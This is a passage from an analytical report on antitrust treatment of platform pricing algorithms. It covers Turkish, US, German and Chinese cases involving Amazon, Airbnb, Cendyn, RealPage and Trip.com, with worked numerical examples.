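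A legal test that favoured fixed rules could also discourage useful products. Under such a test, a rule that matches the Buy Box price would look safer than Airbnb's Smart Pricing, which learns from past bookings, even though matching worried the Turkish authority most.

### Why similar tools met different outcomes

The Board described all three tools as voluntary and adjustable by sellers, and it found no meeting of minds among the sellers. The outcomes differed mainly because the companies chose different procedures. As Hergüner Bilgen Üçer explains, the Board does not decide whether a company broke the law when it accepts commitments. It could therefore act against Trendyol and Hepsiburada on the basis of a future risk. To fine Amazon, it would have had to prove that an infringement had already taken place, and the low use of the tool made that difficult.

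The results are rather odd. Amazon is allowed to bring back a matching rule, at the risk of a new investigation, but Trendyol and Hepsiburada are not. Yet sellers on those two sites kept a free tool that can undercut rivals, while Amazon's Turkish sellers lost theirs altogether. If matching is risky on every marketplace, a general rule would be fairer than promises from two companies. As of June 2026, the authority had issued no guidelines on competition in digital markets, though it was working on an amendment to the competition act, according to Lexology's *Competition in Digital Markets 2027* (2026).

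No public assessment of the commitments seems to have appeared. Hepsiburada's first report was due a year after the company received the Board's full reasoning, probably by the spring of 2026, but it goes to the authority, not the public.

The three sites were due to change their tools at different times, so the authority could study the effects by comparing prices for the same products on all three before and after each change. Trendyol and Hepsiburada had about two months from receiving the Board's short decision to remove the matching option, while Amazon was due to keep its tool until April 2025. If few sellers on Trendyol and Hepsiburada had used the matching rule, its removal probably had little effect on prices, and the main benefit of the commitments would be to stop the practice from spreading.

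## United States law on shared pricing algorithms

The Turkish Board cleared Amazon's tool largely because it found no agreement among the sellers, and American cases also depend on whether competitors agreed with each other. Hotels that agree to follow one company's price recommendations are fixing prices, even if each can reject a recommendation, but hotels that independently buy the same software are probably doing nothing illegal. Two federal appeals courts have considered claims about casino-hotels that used the same program. In August 2025 one upheld the dismissal of guests' claims about Las Vegas, and in July 2026 the other let similar claims about Atlantic City go ahead.

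### What a plaintiff must prove

Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires proof that at least two parties made an agreement and that it restrained trade unreasonably. Courts treat an agreement between competitors on prices as automatically unreasonable, or illegal "per se", and do not ask whether buyers gained anything from it. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which requires the plaintiff to show that the agreement harmed competition in a particular market. The court then weighs that harm against any benefits.

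Under the rule of reason, a platform could defend its pricing tool with evidence like the car-rental experiment, in which renters paid less per hour. That evidence would not help under the per se rule, because American courts also condemn agreements among competitors on maximum prices.

Some cases are easy because the sellers agreed first and used software afterwards. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, agreed to plead guilty to fixing prices with other sellers and writing code to carry out the plan. This was the American side of the British poster case that the Turkish Board considered.

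A hub-and-spoke case is harder to prove. The plaintiff has to show an agreement among the spokes, which courts call the rim, and written proof of one is rare. Courts therefore accept circumstantial evidence. The competitors must have behaved alike, and further facts, known as plus factors, must suggest that they did not make similar decisions independently. The Third Circuit's *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), the ruling on Atlantic City, lists three main kinds: a motive to conspire, conduct that would make no sense for a firm competing on its own, and signs of an ordinary conspiracy.

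Competitors can form an illegal conspiracy by acting on a shared invitation, even without proof that they discussed it. In *Interstate Circuit*, a Supreme Court case from 1939, a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight and asked them to impose minimum ticket prices on other cinemas. Nobody proved that the distributors had discussed it, but the court upheld the finding of a conspiracy because each knew that the plan involved the others and went along with it. The European court reasoned similarly about the Eturas notice.

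Most American rulings on pricing algorithms come at the start of a case, when the defendant asks the judge to dismiss the complaint. The judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and decides only whether they make an illegal agreement plausible. These rulings show what plaintiffs must allege, but they are not evidence of how a tool affected prices. Plaintiffs who get past this stage can demand internal documents and learn how the software works.

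### Uber's fares and *Meyer v. Kalanick*

Spencer Meyer, an Uber passenger, sued Travis Kalanick, the company's co-founder and then-chief executive, in New York in December 2015. Meyer argued that Uber's drivers were independent businesses that ought to compete on fares, and that Kalanick had organised them into a cartel. Meyer claimed that by accepting Uber's terms, the drivers had all agreed to charge whatever its algorithm set, including higher "surge" fares at busy times.

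Kalanick replied that each driver had accepted the terms for their own reasons. In March 2016 Judge Jed Rakoff refused to dismiss the case. He found it plausible that drivers gave up competing on fares because they knew the others had done the same, since a driver who charged surge fares alone would lose passengers to cheaper drivers. He also let Meyer argue that Uber's agreements with its drivers failed the rule of reason.

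The inference that the drivers agreed with one another is open to doubt. The app brings in passengers, so a driver could want to join even if all the other drivers set their own fares. Identical terms show that the drivers accepted one pricing system, but not that any of them accepted it because the others had.

No court settled the question. Uber joined the case and relied on a clause in its terms that sent disputes with passengers to arbitration. Rakoff held that Meyer had not agreed to the clause, but the federal appeals court for New York disagreed in 2017. An arbitrator ruled for Uber in 2020, and Rakoff refused to set that decision aside.

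Other marketplaces can use the same defence. Airbnb's terms for American users also require arbitration, so guests who believe its pricing tool is illegal would struggle to bring a class action. Government agencies haven't accepted those terms, so they could still sue.

### Las Vegas: separate licences with one supplier

Caesars, Wynn and other hotel companies on the Las Vegas Strip licensed pricing software from Cendyn. Each hotel supplied data on its own prices and bookings, a linked tool collected rivals' public rates, and the software recommended a price for each room at least once a day. Guests sued, claiming first that the hotels had agreed among themselves to use Cendyn and follow its advice, and second that the separate licences had together raised prices. The trial court dismissed both claims, and the guests abandoned the first on appeal.

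In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, the Ninth Circuit had to assume that the hotels had no agreement with each other, so it considered how each hotel's software licence restricted the hotel by itself. The licence required the hotel to pay for the software, but did not require it to accept the recommended prices or prevent it from using another supplier.

The judges compared Cendyn with a market research firm. If the firm tells several hotels that guests like to sleep late, each may start charging for a late check-out. Prices then go up, but each hotel can still win guests by charging less than its neighbours. A rule against sharing a supplier would force some hotels to hire a worse firm or do without one.

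The comparison is partly sound. In Hickok's model, better information about demand made buyers worse off even though sellers competed as hard as before, and section 1 provides no remedy for that. The comparison works less well for software that recommends prices. Someone who designs prices for competing firms can account for how those firms affect one another, and Harrington found that this could hurt buyers even when the average price stayed the same.

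The Sling's *The Antitrust Case Against Airbnb*, an article by an economist who has testified for plaintiffs in similar cases, criticizes the ruling more directly. It argues that a firm that knows its rival will follow the software's high price has an incentive to match it. But a rival who is sure to charge a high price is usually the easiest to undercut, as the earlier commission example showed. The argument also needs a reason for the firm not to undercut, such as software that responds quickly to price cuts or a penalty for ignoring the recommendation.

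A better objection is that the court never weighed the effects of Cendyn's licences under the rule of reason, because it held that they did not restrain trade in hotel rooms at all. It held that Cendyn was no more part of the supply chain for those rooms than a hotel's tax adviser would be. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* warns that this reasoning exempts shared pricing software from scrutiny. The judges feared the opposite, that a hotel would have to defend its contract with a house painter whenever room rates rose. That fear seems exaggerated, because Cendyn recommends room rates and a painter has no influence over them.

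Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 20 April 2026. The lower court's ruling is narrower than it may look. In footnotes, the judges said that their analysis might change if Cendyn had shared hotels' confidential information, and that competitors who agree to follow non-binding advice are still fixing prices. They also left open what happens when a firm hands binding pricing decisions to someone else.

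### Atlantic City: pooled data and the missing rim

The second case also involved Cendyn, this time with casino-hotels in Atlantic City. The guests kept their hub-and-spoke claim. They alleged that each hotel sent Cendyn its current prices and occupancy, that the software used every hotel's private data to recommend rates to the others, and that all the hotels knew this. The trial judge found no agreement among the hotels themselves and dismissed the case, partly because they had signed up at different times over 14 years. The Third Circuit reversed the dismissal on 29 July 2026.

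It looked at what the hotels did once they were all using the software, which was by mid-2018 at the latest. According to the guests, the hotels accepted about 90% of the recommended rates. They rented 5% fewer rooms in 2022 than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them. Inflation accounts for more than half of that increase, since American consumer prices rose by about 14% over the same years. But the guests also pointed to the period before the pandemic, when rates at individual hotels rose by $15 to $60 while occupancy fell at nearly all of them.

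The court found this suspicious because a casino has an unusually strong reason to fill its rooms. If a hotel rents 70 rooms at $150 and could rent 77 at $135, cutting the rate would lower its room revenue from $10,500 to $10,395, so an ordinary hotel would keep the higher price. But if each room also brings in $100 of gambling profit, the seven extra rooms add $700, and the casino-hotel ends up $595 better off. A hotel that expected its rivals to match the cut would gain less, but the guests alleged more than cautious pricing. A Cendyn executive had publicly urged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom", and the company had led discussions with hotel managers about avoiding price wars.

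There are possible explanations besides collusion for the hotels keeping their rates up as rooms emptied, though the judges could think of none. The software may have shown each hotel that it had been charging too little, or it may have ignored gambling profits, much as Airbnb's tool ignores hosts' costs. The guests will need evidence against both explanations later, but at this stage they only had to make an agreement plausible.

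The hotels' right to reject a recommendation was no defense, because an agreement on prices is illegal even if the parties sometimes depart from it. The guests did not have to explain how the algorithm worked, since they could hardly have known before seeing Cendyn's documents. The court added that using a pricing algorithm is not wrong in itself.

| | Las Vegas | Atlantic City |
|---|---|---|
| Claim before the appeals court | Separate licences raised prices | Hotels agreed to fix prices through Cendyn |
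| Alleged use of rivals' private data | No | Yes |
| Alleged acceptance of recommendations | 90%, from Cendyn's marketing | 90% |
| Could hotels override the price? | Yes, with permission | Yes, with permission |
| Result | Dismissal upheld | Case goes ahead |

Lawyers disagree about how far the rulings conflict. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels*, write that the rulings arguably create a split between the courts, which would make a Supreme Court hearing more likely. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) describes the rulings as largely compatible, which seems right because the claims were different. It also lists the hotels' adherence to recommended prices as a difference, but the Las Vegas guests had cited the same 90% adherence figure. The clearest factual difference between the cases is the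 private data.

Holland & Knight (2026) sees a consensus forming that complaints tend to survive if they allege pooled confidential data and fail otherwise. Pooling is useful evidence of an agreement, because a hotel has little reason to let competitors benefit from its booking figures unless it expects something in return. But it is a poor guide to whether prices will rise, because the matching and resetting rules described earlier can raise prices using only public ones.

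### RealPage and the settlement over rents

RealPage sells the most widely used rent-setting software for American apartment buildings. The Justice Department, joined by several states, sued it in August 2024 and added six property management companies as defendants in January 2025. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains that the section 1 case rested on two agreements by landlords, one to share private data through RealPage and the other to use software that they knew was built to align their rents. The department also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for this software, saying that rivals without the same private data could not compete.

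The second theory goes further than the Las Vegas ruling because, under it, each landlord's decision to use the software as designed is part of the alignment. Besides forecasting demand, the software applied rules called "guardrails," which overrode the model in ways that, according to the department, tended to push rents above the competitive level.

On 24 November 2025 the department and RealPage proposed a settlement. Its main terms distinguish between the data the software uses to price a particular flat and the data used to train the underlying model.

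| Subject | What the settlement requires |
|---|---|
| Pricing a flat | No private data from competing landlords, with narrow exceptions |
| Training the model | Private data must be at least 12 months old and not come from active leases |
| Geography | The existing models may not distinguish areas smaller than a state |
| Overrides | RealPage may not hinder a landlord who rejects a price |
| Automatic acceptance | Each landlord must choose the settings |
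| Limits on price changes | The same limit must apply to increases and cuts |
| Meetings | No discussion of pricing strategies or of trends based on private data |
| Supervision | A monitor for three years, which the department can extend by up to 18 months |

One exception lets an owner whose building has too little history use data from another owner's building. The other building must be in a different metropolitan area, and competing owners in one area may not use the same data.

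The rule on equal limits deals with software settings that let rents rise more easily than they fall. Suppose a landlord's software automatically accepts increases of up to 5% but cuts of only up to 1%. If the recommended rent rises from $1,500 to $1,560, the tenant pays more at once. If the recommendation then returns to $1,500, a cut of nearly 4%, the rent stays at $1,560 until an employee approves the change.

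RealPage pays no financial penalty under its settlement with the Department of Justice, according to Real Estate News' *RealPage, DOJ reach settlement in antitrust lawsuit* (2025). Common Dreams reported that Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly group, called the deal a sham and objected that fixing prices with public data is still price-fixing. His objection is correct as a matter of law, and the settlement does not permit landlords to agree on rents. But it lets competing landlords keep using one model that reacts to the same advertised rents. Margins rose at competing German petrol stations even though their prices were public.

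A federal court has to approve the settlement, although RealPage agreed to follow its terms in the meantime. In a note from about March 2026, published by Conventus Law, the law firm Linklaters still described the settlement as proposed and said that the case against landlords was continuing. The settlement also left in place separate suits by state attorneys general and a class action by renters in Tennessee, according to CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent Software*.

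The second step of the test is still unsettled, and judges in the private cases over rents have applied it differently. In 2023 the judge in Tennessee let the renters' main claims go ahead under the rule of reason. A year later a judge in Washington State accepted a per se claim against Yardi, another supplier of rent software. A plaintiff with similar facts could therefore have to prove harm to the whole market in one court but only an agreement in another.

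### Does Smart Pricing invite price-fixing?

An article in The Sling argues that Airbnb has at least invited its hosts to fix prices. Neighbouring hosts are competitors, but Smart Pricing replaces their separate decisions with one algorithm's prediction of what guests will pay. Airbnb encourages hosts to use the tool by telling them that a "competitive" price improves their position in search results, and hosts who turn it on accept the invitation. The article concludes that courts should apply the per se rule. It cites no lawsuit or agency action against Airbnb over the tool, and ends with the hope that the authorities are watching.

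An invitation to collude that nobody accepts does not violate section 1 of the Sherman Act. The Federal Trade Commission can challenge one under section 5 of the FTC Act, but it has used that power against companies that proposed higher prices to their rivals in fairly plain terms. Offering hosts a tool that adjusts their prices is very different from making such a proposal.

The main difficulty is proving the rim, meaning an agreement among the hosts themselves. Complying with the letter in *Interstate Circuit* made sense for a distributor only if the others complied too. A host can benefit from Smart Pricing whatever the neighbours do, because it saves time and may fill empty nights, so turning it on is weak evidence of a shared plan. Most hosts in the data described earlier also did not use it, whereas all the Atlantic City defendants used Cendyn.

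Hosts opt in to Airbnb's pricing tool, set their own minimum and maximum prices, and can override any price. These facts help Airbnb, but the Atlantic City hotels could also override prices. How often hosts override prices, and how much trouble it causes them, would matter more than their formal right to do it. Hosts who also accept the price range proposed by Airbnb's newer tool would have less independence than the settings appear to give them.

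The evidence on prices also favours Airbnb. Hosts who adopted the tool in the American study described earlier lowered their prices on average, and Airbnb says it often encourages hosts to do so. This makes a scheme to raise prices less plausible but doesn't rule one out, because hosts who had been charging far too much could cut their prices and still be above the competitive level. If a plaintiff proved that hosts had agreed to follow the tool, lower prices would be no defence under the per se rule.

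Airbnb's position is weakest on private data. Its model uses information about nearby homes that a competing host cannot see, such as how often guests view them or contact their owners. RealPage's settlement would probably forbid this kind of input when the software prices a particular flat. But the settlement binds only RealPage, and the Justice Department wrote that the right limits depend on the industry. Airbnb also collects much of the data by running the marketplace, while RealPage drew on landlords' own management systems. A plaintiff would still have to show that hosts knew the data was pooled and relied on one another to follow the suggested prices.

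The Sling also suggests that Airbnb may be coercing hosts, with an algorithm that ranks them lower if they refuse Smart Pricing, but it offers no evidence of this. Rewarding a low price is different from rewarding use of the tool, since a host can lower a price by hand. If Airbnb did demote hosts for refusing the tool's prices, the case against it would be much stronger.

A plaintiff could instead rely on Airbnb's contracts with individual hosts. The tax-adviser comparison would be weaker for Airbnb than for Cendyn, because Airbnb sells the stays as well as advising on their price. A court might therefore apply the rule of reason, provided the plaintiff first showed that an optional tool restrained trade. The Sling cites an estimate that Airbnb has 43% of the American market for short-term rentals, but that share would be much smaller if the market included hotels. The court would probably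 consider benefits to hosts as well as harm to guests, as the Supreme Court considered both merchants and cardholders in its 2018 American Express case.

### California's AB 325

California has made some of these cases easier to bring. AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, added rules on common pricing algorithms to the state's antitrust statute, the Cartwright Act. AB 325 defines a common pricing algorithm as any methodology, including software, that two or more persons use and that draws on competitor data to recommend, align, stabilise, set or otherwise influence a price or commercial term. The data need not be private.

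The law permits common pricing algorithms but forbids two kinds of conduct involving them. First, nobody may use or distribute one as part of an agreement that restrains trade, which the Cartwright Act already largely covered. Second, nobody who uses or distributes one may coerce another person into adopting the price or term it recommends. The second ban is the main change, because it can apply to a platform acting alone. Under it, a plaintiff does not have to prove that sellers had an agreement or that the platform is dominant.

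The table applies the law to tools described earlier, supposing that each operated in California. No settled case law yet supports these answers.

| Tool | Is it a common pricing algorithm? | Does it coerce sellers? |
|---|---|---|
| Airbnb's Smart Pricing | Yes, it uses data on nearby homes | Not while hosts can refuse it without a penalty |
| Amazon's rule for matching the Buy Box | Probably, it uses a rival's public price | No, the seller chooses the rule |
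| Amazon's rule based on the shop's own sales | Probably not, unless Amazon's price ceiling brings in rivals' prices | No |
| Airbnb's automatic last-minute discount | No, the host sets it without rivals' data | No |
| Ageras's estimated market price | Yes, it drew on earlier bids | Possibly, because low bids carried a higher percentage fee |

The law does not define coercion, so some cases are hard to predict. Blocking a seller who rejects the recommended price would surely count as coercion, while a reminder that the seller's price is too high surely would not. Lower placement in search results could be judged either way. For a host who depends on Airbnb, it may be worse than a fee.

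AB 325 also changes what a complaint under the Cartwright Act must contain. The plaintiff must state facts that make an agreement plausible, but need not state facts that tend to rule out independent action by the defendants. If ten sellers adopt the same tool and their prices rise together, a defendant can no longer defeat the complaint just by pointing out that each seller might have adopted the tool for convenience. The plaintiff still needs some reason to infer an agreement, and must prove it later. Federal courts apply their own pleading rules, so the change matters mainly in California's state courts.

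The International Center for Law & Economics gave critics of broad rules on shared software a strong example in the Atlantic City appeal, when it asked whether petrol stations would break the law by using spreadsheets with the same pricing formula. The Third Circuit answered that the guests had alleged much more than that. Under AB 325, a shared spreadsheet would meet the definition if it used competitors' prices, but its users would be liable only if there was also an agreement or coercion. A small software supplier may not want to rely on that distinction, because defending even a weak claim is expensive and the easier pleading standard lets more weak claims through along with the good ones.

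The two bans in AB 325 also cover less than its broad definition suggests. If twenty shops on Amazon each choose to match the Buy Box price, they may all be using a common pricing algorithm, and buyers may pay more as a result, but AB 325 does not prohibit this without an agreement or coercion. The Turkish commitments would have removed the matching option whether or not anyone had been coerced.

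Most other state laws on pricing algorithms concern rented homes. Paul, Weiss' *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino Hotels* notes that New York's restrictions apply to residential rents, so they do not cover the tools that Amazon gives its sellers.

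## When a platform penalises sellers for their prices

California's ban on coercion is new, and most authorities that object to a platform's pressure on prices have to use laws against the abuse of market power. In February 2026 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, used such laws to stop Amazon from hiding or removing offers it considered too expensive. In July China penalised Trip.com for demanding the lowest room prices from hotels and changing those prices with its own software. American authorities accuse Amazon of penalising sellers who charge less on other websites.

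### How a suggestion becomes a demand

A platform can turn a suggested price into a required one by demoting or removing offers at other prices, withholding the Buy Box from them, or charging a higher fee. Ageras, for example, charged a higher fee on low bids.

Suppose a shop on Amazon's German site buys shoes for €60 a pair and pays Amazon a 15% commission on each sale. It sells ten pairs a day with the Buy Box and one a day without it. The shop wants to charge €90 a pair, but Amazon withholds the Buy Box from any offer priced above a cap.

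| Amazon's cap | Shop's daily profit if it charges the cap | Shop's daily profit if it stays at €90 |
|---|---|---|
| €85 | €122.50 | €16.50 |
| €75 | €37.50 | €16.50 |
| €72 | €12.00 | €16.50 |
| €70 | −€5.00 | €16.50 |

The shop remains free to charge what it likes, but it will obey any cap above about €72.50. If the cap is lower, the shop earns more by keeping its price at €90 and selling one pair a day.

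The threat works because the shop has few other places to find those customers. If a small marketplace that brought in a tenth of the shop's sales made the same threat, the shop could ignore the cap or leave. The legal question therefore concerns market power rather than agreement.

A shop loses its position to a cheaper rival when the ranking rewards lower prices, but under a price cap even the cheapest shop on the page can lose the Buy Box, whether or not another shop gets it.

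### How Amazon decides that a price is too high

According to Linklaters' *Amazon’s price control scheme prohibited*, Amazon applies three checks to sellers' prices. It uses statistical models and machine learning to calculate its caps from current and past prices on its own site and in other online shops.

| Amazon's label for the price | What triggers it | What happens to the offer |
|---|---|---|
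| Pricing error | The price is far above the cap | Amazon removes it |
| Significantly high price | The price is above the cap | It loses the Buy Box |
| Uncompetitive price | The price, including delivery, is above the lowest price at a competing outside shop | It loses the Buy Box |

Offers that fail the second or third check may also appear lower in search results and lose access to advertising on Amazon. If every seller of a product fails, the page may have no Buy Box.

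For the third check, Amazon uses an internal list of outside shops, as PPC Land's *Germany bans Amazon from controlling third-party seller prices on marketplace* (2026) explains. A seller who charges €85 plus €5 for delivery would fail if a shop on the list sold the same shoes for €88. Amazon then shows the seller a price it considers competitive and asks them to change theirs.

Amazon warns sellers in its terms that they can lose visibility, but doesn't explain how it calculates the price caps. Because the caps change with other prices, a seller can lose the Buy Box without changing its own price.

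A seller who types €850 instead of €85 probably wants Amazon's first check to catch the mistake. The other two checks mostly affect prices that sellers chose on purpose.

### The German decision

The Bundeskartellamt opened its investigation in November 2022 and surveyed many online sellers. On 2 June 2025 it published its preliminary view that Amazon's price controls were probably illegal (Bundeskartellamt, 2025). It objected that Amazon set the caps at its own discretion and that sellers could not see how they were set. It also feared that strict caps would leave some sellers unable to cover their costs, and that matching the lowest outside price across the whole marketplace would discourage other online shops from cutting their own prices.

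Amazon's position in the market made these concerns more serious. Its German site handles about 60% of the country's online retail sales. Amazon's own retail arm makes about 40% of the sales on the site, so the company was putting pressure on the prices of its direct competitors.

On 5 February 2026 the authority prohibited all three checks in their existing form. It gave Amazon three months to propose solutions and nine months to stop. It based the decision partly on the ordinary ban on abuse of dominance, in section 19 of the German competition act and Article 102 of the EU treaty. It also relied on section 19a(2) of the German act, which applies to companies that the authority has designated as having "paramount significance for competition across markets".

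Section 19a lets the authority prohibit certain practices without first proving that the company dominates a particular market, according to Chambers' *Dawn of Disgorgement*. The authority designated Amazon in 2022, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld the designation in April 2024 (Bundesgerichtshof, *Federal Court of Justice confirms Amazon’s paramount significance for competition across markets*, 2024). Alphabet, Apple, Meta and Microsoft have the same status.

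Amazon may still control sellers' prices in exceptional cases, such as price gouging, but only under certain conditions. When it reduces an offer's chance of winning the Buy Box, it must consider factors such as stock and delivery speed as well as price. It may not leave the Buy Box empty just because every seller charges more than Amazon would like. Its terms must explain how the mechanism works, how often the caps change and what the penalties are. If a seller loses visibility, Amazon must send them a notice identifying the product, the time, the price that triggered the penalty and the threshold.

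It is less clear when a price becomes excessive. Jones Day's *German Competition Authority Fines Amazon for Allegedly Influencing Prices of Third-Party Sellers* (2026) points out that the authority's press release does not specify the threshold. If it were double the usual price, for instance, a shop could charge up to €170 for shoes that usually sell for €85 before Amazon could act.

The notices could also lead sellers to raise prices. Sellers who learn that the threshold for a shoe is €95 know how far they can raise their prices, and competing sellers who receive the same figure might all move towards it. This matters less if the threshold is so high that few sellers would want to charge it.

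The authority also ordered Amazon to surrender €58.8 million. The order's purpose is to take away what Amazon gained from the infringement, although some legal commentators called it a fine. Since a reform in 2023, German law presumes that a company's gain is at least 1% of its domestic turnover from the products or services concerned. If the authority used that minimum, the turnover was €5.88 billion, but according to Chambers, the authority has not explained its calculation. The sum covers only part of the gain, so Amazon may have to pay more.

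### Amazon's reply and the appeal

Amazon replied that it would be "the only retailer in Germany forced to promote uncompetitive prices to customers". It said shoppers would think they were getting good value when they were not, and would lose trust in the store. It also said that sellers are free to set their own prices and that its policies apply equally to all offers. Amazon argued that the decision is based on a law particular to Germany, conflicts with the consumer standards of EU competition law and will divide the single market.

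The Federal Court of Justice will hear the appeal on 26 January 2027 (Schebitz, 2026, *BGH verhandelt über Preiskontrollen bei Amazon*). Amazon said in February that it would run the store as usual while it prepared its case. It had nine months to comply with the order, and that period ended in early November 2026 unless the court suspended the order at Amazon's separate request.

The court's legal basis will matter outside Germany. If it upholds the decision only under section 19a, the reasoning will apply directly to five companies in Germany. If it also accepts the authority's case under Article 102, other European authorities could use the same argument against any dominant marketplace.

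### Whether the caps help buyers

Wolters Kluwer's *A Bee in the Bundeskartellamt's Bonnet* doubts that the decision will help consumers at all. It predicts that shoppers will see Buy Box offers that no longer reflect market prices. This criticism is fair in the short run. If the only seller of a shoe on Amazon charges €120 and other websites charge €90, a shopper who presses the main button without comparing pays €30 too much. Hiding the button gives the seller a strong reason to cut the price.

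The criticism is weaker where several sellers offer the same product. The decision does not appear to stop Amazon from preferring the cheaper of two otherwise similar offers, so competition for the Buy Box would still push prices down.

The authority's concern for sellers is plausible, but it does not by itself show that buyers are worse off. Wolters Kluwer puts the average net margin at 12.5% for four-fifths of the products that sellers offer on the German marketplace, and says that sellers lose money on the rest. On a €90 sale, a 12.5% margin is €11.25. A cap of €81 would reduce what the seller receives after commission by €7.65, leaving a margin of €3.60. Wolters Kluwer uses the margins to argue that the authority's account lacks nuance, but they also show how little many sellers can cut their prices before they lose money.

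If a seller with high costs leaves and efficient sellers remain, buyers may lose nothing. Buyers are worse off if so many sellers leave that the rest face little competition, or if Amazon's retail arm becomes the only seller. Amazon could then raise its price, and it would also control the cap. The authority expects small and medium-sized sellers to be the most likely to leave. Their departure could reduce the range of products even where prices stay low, because small shops often sell things that large retailers don't find worthwhile to stock.

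The argument about rival shops is stronger. Suppose an outside shop buys shoes for €60, sells ten pairs a day at €85, and is considering cutting its price to €79.

| | Pairs sold per day | Outside shop's daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| It stays at €85 | 10 | €250 |
| It cuts to €79 and Amazon's sellers stay at €85 | 20 | €380 |
| It cuts to €79 and Amazon's sellers soon match it | 11 | €209 |

If the shop cuts its price anyway, Amazon's customers benefit within hours. If it expects Amazon's sellers to match the cut, it keeps its price at €85, and buyers on both sites pay €6 more than they might have. Automatic matching rules create the same problem between two sellers, but here one company creates it across 60% of online retail.

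The size of the effect is uncertain. The authority's 2025 statement describes how matching could discourage price cuts but does not estimate how many it prevented. Some shops would cut their prices regardless, for example to clear old stock. Amazon's sellers would also match many cuts voluntarily, since Automate Pricing offers a rule for doing so. The German decision does not prohibit that rule, so outside shops may still find it hard to win customers by charging less.

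Andreas Mundt, the authority's president, suggested that Amazon could encourage lower prices by reducing its fees. This would probably help only a little. In the earlier example with two sellers and a cost of 40 per sale, cutting the commission from 15% to 10% would lower the competitive price from 64.7 to 63.0. A lower commission would also do little to stop a seller from overcharging shoppers who don't compare prices.

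The three checks therefore deserve different treatment. Removing obvious pricing mistakes protects buyers and rarely hurts sellers. A cap well above normal prices could be useful if sellers knew how it worked. The comparison with outside shops carries the greatest long-run risk because it reduces the reward for cutting prices elsewhere. The authority's case is strongest against this check.

### When the cheaper price is the seller's own

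The check against outside prices can also raise prices. If a seller on Amazon offers the shoes for less on its own website, it can get the Buy Box back by charging more there. If another company offers the lower price, the seller can only cut its own price or accept the penalty.

Amazon once explicitly barred its sellers from charging less elsewhere. It dropped this "price parity" clause after Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, intervened in 2013 (*Proceedings against Amazon*). American authorities argue that Amazon now achieves the same result through penalties. California sued in September 2022, and the Federal Trade Commission and 17 states sued a year later. The commission alleges that Amazon searches the web for lower prices and, when it finds one, can take away the seller's Buy Box or bury the offer in search results.

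Suppose a shoe shop needs to keep an average of $70 a pair after fees. It sells four-fifths of its shoes on Amazon, where fees total 30% of the price, and the rest on a website where they total 10%. The table assumes that these shares of sales stay the same.

| | Shop can charge different prices | Shop must charge one price |
|---|---|---|
| Fees as they are | $100 on Amazon, $78 on the other site | $95 on both |
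| Amazon raises its charges to 40% | $117 on Amazon, $78 on the other site | $106 on both |
| The other site drops its charges | $100 on Amazon, $70 on the other site | $92 on both |

With the present fees, if the shop charges the same price on both sites, Amazon's customers pay $5 less and buyers on the other site pay $17 more, so the average price hardly changes. The shop could instead charge $78 on both sites, but it would then keep only $54 from each Amazon sale.

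The harm comes later, when Amazon raises its fees. If the shop can charge different prices on the two sites, buyers see a gap of $39 and many will leave Amazon. If the shop must charge the same price on both, buyers see no gap and have no reason to switch. The other site gains little by cutting its fees, because the shop cannot charge less there than on Amazon. Both sites can therefore charge sellers more, and buyers on both pay higher prices.

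Amazon argued in Germany that it should not have to promote uncompetitive prices. That argument applies here too, and a shopper who misses a cheaper offer elsewhere loses money. But hiding the Amazon offer does not tell the shopper where to find the cheaper one. A notice showing the lower outside price would, although a marketplace has little reason to send customers to another site.

The courts have not yet decided whether Amazon penalised sellers as alleged or whether the practice raised prices. As of early 2026, California's case was scheduled for trial in January 2027 and the federal case for February 2027.

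### Trip.com and the lowest hotel price

Trip.com's software could change hotels' prices directly, so it did not wait for hotels to respond to a penalty. The Chinese company, known at home as Ctrip, divided hotels into tiers and gave those in the top "special" tier the most visibility in return for selling rooms online only through Trip.com.

"Gold" hotels could use other platforms, but their rooms had to be at least 20 yuan or 5% cheaper on Trip.com. Hotels without a badge could not charge more on Trip.com than elsewhere. Dai, Cheng and Wang (2026), in *让平台经济规范向好*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, describe how Trip.com enforced these rules. It compared prices automatically, and when it found a lower one on another platform, its "price adjustment assistant" or a similar tool cut the hotel's price on Trip.com. The company also reduced hotels' visibility, took away their badges or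 deducted money from their deposits. One Beijing hotel manager said that even the front-desk price had to be higher than the price on the app.

Suppose Trip.com takes a 15% commission and a rival platform takes 5%. A gold hotel charges 380 yuan on Trip.com and 400 on the rival, so it keeps 323 yuan from a Trip.com booking. It could charge 340 on the rival platform and keep the same amount. But Trip.com would then cut the hotel's price on Trip.com to about 320, leaving the hotel with 272 yuan per booking there. The hotel therefore stays at 400 on the rival platform, so the rival's lower commission does not lead to a lower price for guests.

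On 25 July 2026 China's State Administration for Market Regulation found that Trip.com had abused its dominance in online hotel booking since 2020 through the exclusive deals and the lowest-price demand. According to the official statement in Yicai's *滥用市场支配地位实施垄断行为 携程被罚没51.79亿元* (2026), the regulator fined the company 3.52 billion yuan, or 7.5% of its 2025 sales in China, and confiscated another 1.66 billion. The two sums total about $765 million. The company also had to return 122 million yuan in deposits to hotels.

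Trip.com accepted the decision and published 19 corrective measures the same day. It had already withdrawn the price adjustment assistant in March and now shut down the second tool. National Business Daily's *携程集团就行政处罚决定公布十九项整改措施* (2026) reports that the company also promised to delete the contract terms that let it change hotels' prices, and to forbid staff from changing a price without the hotel's clear consent. The regulator said it would supervise these changes.

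Guests probably paid lower prices in the short run, at least on Trip.com. Bloomberg's *Hotels allege predatory pricing, forced exclusivity in Trip.com antitrust probe* (2026) found that room rates in China were falling despite record numbers of travellers, and that many hotel operators blamed the company. Other causes, such as too many new rooms, could also have lowered rates.

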